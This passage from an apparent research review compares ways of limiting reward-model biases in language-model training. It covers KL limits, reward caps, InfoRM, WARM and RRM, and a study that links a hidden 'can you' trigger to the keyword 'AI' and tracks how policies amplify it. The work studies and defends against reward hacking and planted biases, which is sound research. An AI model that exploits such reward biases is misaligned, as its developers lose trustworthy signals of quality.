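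Pinsker's inequality still holds in this case, so a tight KL limit still prevents a large fall in average quality. But we can no longer expect a higher reward to bring better responses. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, so this failure is more a risk for other rewards than an explanation of current biases.

Capping the reward removes heavy tails. If scores can differ by at most $B$, optimization can make a response at most $e^{B/\beta}$ times more likely. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the factor is 148. But a cap doesn't stop small biases, and the triple-space bonus of 0.41 could fit within a range of 1. With $\beta = 0.02$, the limit on how much more likely a response can become is far too high to matter. A cap also prevents the policy from learning the difference between a good answer and an excellent one if both reach the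 maximum score.

Stopping early limits optimization too, though the developer needs a trustworthy benchmark to choose the stopping point, as in the Dynalize experiments.

### One keyword against three methods

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested InfoRM, WARM and RRM on a bias that the methods' designers hadn't chosen. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy so that when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were good and used the word "AI" often, while the rest were poor and didn't use the word.

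GPT-4.1 ranked four responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a training pair. In 41.21% of pairs only the winner contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the loser did. The rankings were reasonable because the answers with "AI" were better. When Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 similar answers with and without the word, it chose the version without it 79.4% of the time, but the training labels don't record why a response won.

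They trained a standard reward model and the three alternatives on these data and tested each on 1,000 matched pairs. They then used the models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. The bonus relative to spread is the average bonus for "AI" divided by the standard deviation of the model's scores.

| Reward model | Prefers "AI" | Average bonus | Bonus relative to spread | Highest share of responses with "AI" |
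|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.9% | 0.61 | 0.36 | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 100% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 67% |

All three methods still favored the keyword, and two favored it more often than the standard model did. WARM's average bonus was almost the same as the standard model's, but its scores varied less, which made the bias more consistent. We would expect this if averaging had removed the models' separate errors and left the one they shared.

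InfoRM's result also fits its design. When only one response in a pair contained "AI", that response won 99.7% of the time. The keyword was therefore unusually easy to encode and unusually predictive of the winning response, so a bottleneck should keep it.

RRM did best. Its extra pairs reduced the imbalance in the training data from about 340:1 to 2.5:1, and it gave less than half the standard bonus. At $\beta = 0.1$, the smaller bonus would multiply the odds by 15 instead of about 450. Hahm and colleagues used $\beta = 0.001$, a limit so weak that even RRM's smaller bonus could dominate.

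Policies trained with InfoRM and RRM used the keyword less, but they also improved less. They beat the starting policy in 64% and 70% of comparisons, respectively, while WARM's policy won more than 90%. Both differences may have arisen because the InfoRM and RRM policies had moved less far from the starting policy. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would help show whether these methods resist the bias better or just train more slowly.

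The last column of the table also overstates how much of the problem comes from the reward models. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models that preferred answers without "AI" in matched pairs. Best-of-N selection with these models still chose more responses with the word, because the policy's better answers contained it. An unbiased reward model can therefore make a habit more common when better answers happen to have it. When they trained two ordinary policies on biased reward models, the share of responses with "AI" rose by less, from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

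Repeated rounds of fresh labels didn't fully solve the problem either. Over five rounds, the share of pairs in which only the winner contained the keyword "AI" fell from 41% to 17%, and the bias spread much more slowly, but the policy also improved more slowly. By then, both responses in most pairs contained "AI". Such pairs no longer increase the reward model's bias toward the word, but they can't reduce it.

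The test was deliberately hard, with a large quality gap and a policy deliberately trained to link quality with the keyword. The bias didn't grow when the two kinds of answer were about equally good, but with a small gap, best-of-16 selection still tripled the keyword's frequency, from 11.0% to 33.2%. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such a link arises in normal training. The goblins in ChatGPT's responses suggest that a milder one can, since responses with creature words probably also differed in ways the reward was meant to encourage.

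### Who chose the biases in the tests?

The keyword test matters because an outside team chose the bias, whereas most other tests use biases the designers already knew about. Duan and colleagues examined length and formatting. Ng and colleagues planted an agreeable phrase and a link between product features and ratings, then gave their method a measurement of each. Success on such tests shows that a method can handle familiar biases without a separate patch for each, but not that it would handle an unfamiliar one.

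The automated searches do better on this point, since Wang and colleagues didn't choose the biases they found, but they did choose the 20 topics, and their test on seeded biases used three common features. *RewardExplainer* includes known examples of reward hacking in its training data, and at least two of its six biases, padding and assertive wording, were already known. Its gains on JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark from another team, are useful evidence, but that benchmark also consists of biases that somebody had already named.

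A fairer comparison would have one team plant biases and another train the reward models without knowing which biases were planted. These should include rare features, features that depend on the prompt, and tastes that all labelers share, because each breaks the assumption behind at least one method. The test should also measure the policies trained on those reward models. A reward model can correlate less with length and still have a larger gap between easy and hard comparisons, as in the Bayesian results.

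### Combining them with named patches

| Approach | Main cost | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named patch | Low for an edit or penalty, higher for retraining | Biases on the list | Usually reduces the named bias; mixed effects on policies |
| Automated search | Many calls to a judge | Features in or near the sampled text | 10 confirmed biases in one reward model |
| RRM and CROME | Extra pairs and retraining | Features unrelated to the prompt (RRM) or to a list of qualities (CROME) | RRM had moderate gains on style tests and the smallest keyword bonus |
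| Adversarial training | Training an attacker, then retraining | Errors that the attacker reaches and a second model rejects | Finds real exploits; shared errors may remain |
| Bottleneck and Bayesian models | Modified training | Features that don't help predict labels | Better general accuracy; InfoRM kept the keyword |
| Hidden variables from many labelers | Data identified by labeler | Biases that at least one labeler lacks | A proof, but no test on text without a named bias |
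| Ensembles and WARM | Several training runs | Errors that the models don't share | Some gains; WARM kept the keyword |
| KL limits and caps | Less improvement from training | Any bias, up to a limit | Proofs that are often too loose in practice |

Patches for named biases are still needed alongside these methods. On familiar biases, patches often take fewer resources and work better, as the comparison with RRM suggests. The broader methods are more useful for biases that have not been identified. A developer could train with augmented data first and then patch the biases that an automated search still finds. Few studies have tested such combinations, and the side effects of one method could interfere with another.

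Some methods can also help identify a problem that nobody has named. Hahm and colleagues sampled 512 responses per prompt and checked whether they fell into two distinct groups with different rewards. This flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered policy and two for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", which was the hidden trigger. More than half of the flagged prompts were false alarms, so the method is better for deciding where to look than for confirming a bias.

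The most promising combination may be a cap with an audit, because the cap determines how rare the flaws are that the audit must detect. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, optimization can make any group of responses at most 148 times as common at the optimum. If all the unknown flaws together appear in fewer than one in 15,000 reference responses, they will appear in fewer than 1% of optimized ones. Finding no unknown flaws in about 44,000 reference responses would establish this 1% limit with 95% confidence. This result is much better than those of the earlier calculations, in which the bonuses for separate biases could add up without limit.

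The combination still needs a judge who recognizes flaws that nobody has named, and the audit needs many more responses when the optimization is stronger. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would need about 6.6 million. The calculation assumes an ideal optimizer that treats each prompt separately. In real training, a habit can spread from one kind of prompt to another, as happened with the goblins, so a developer would still have to check the trained policy.
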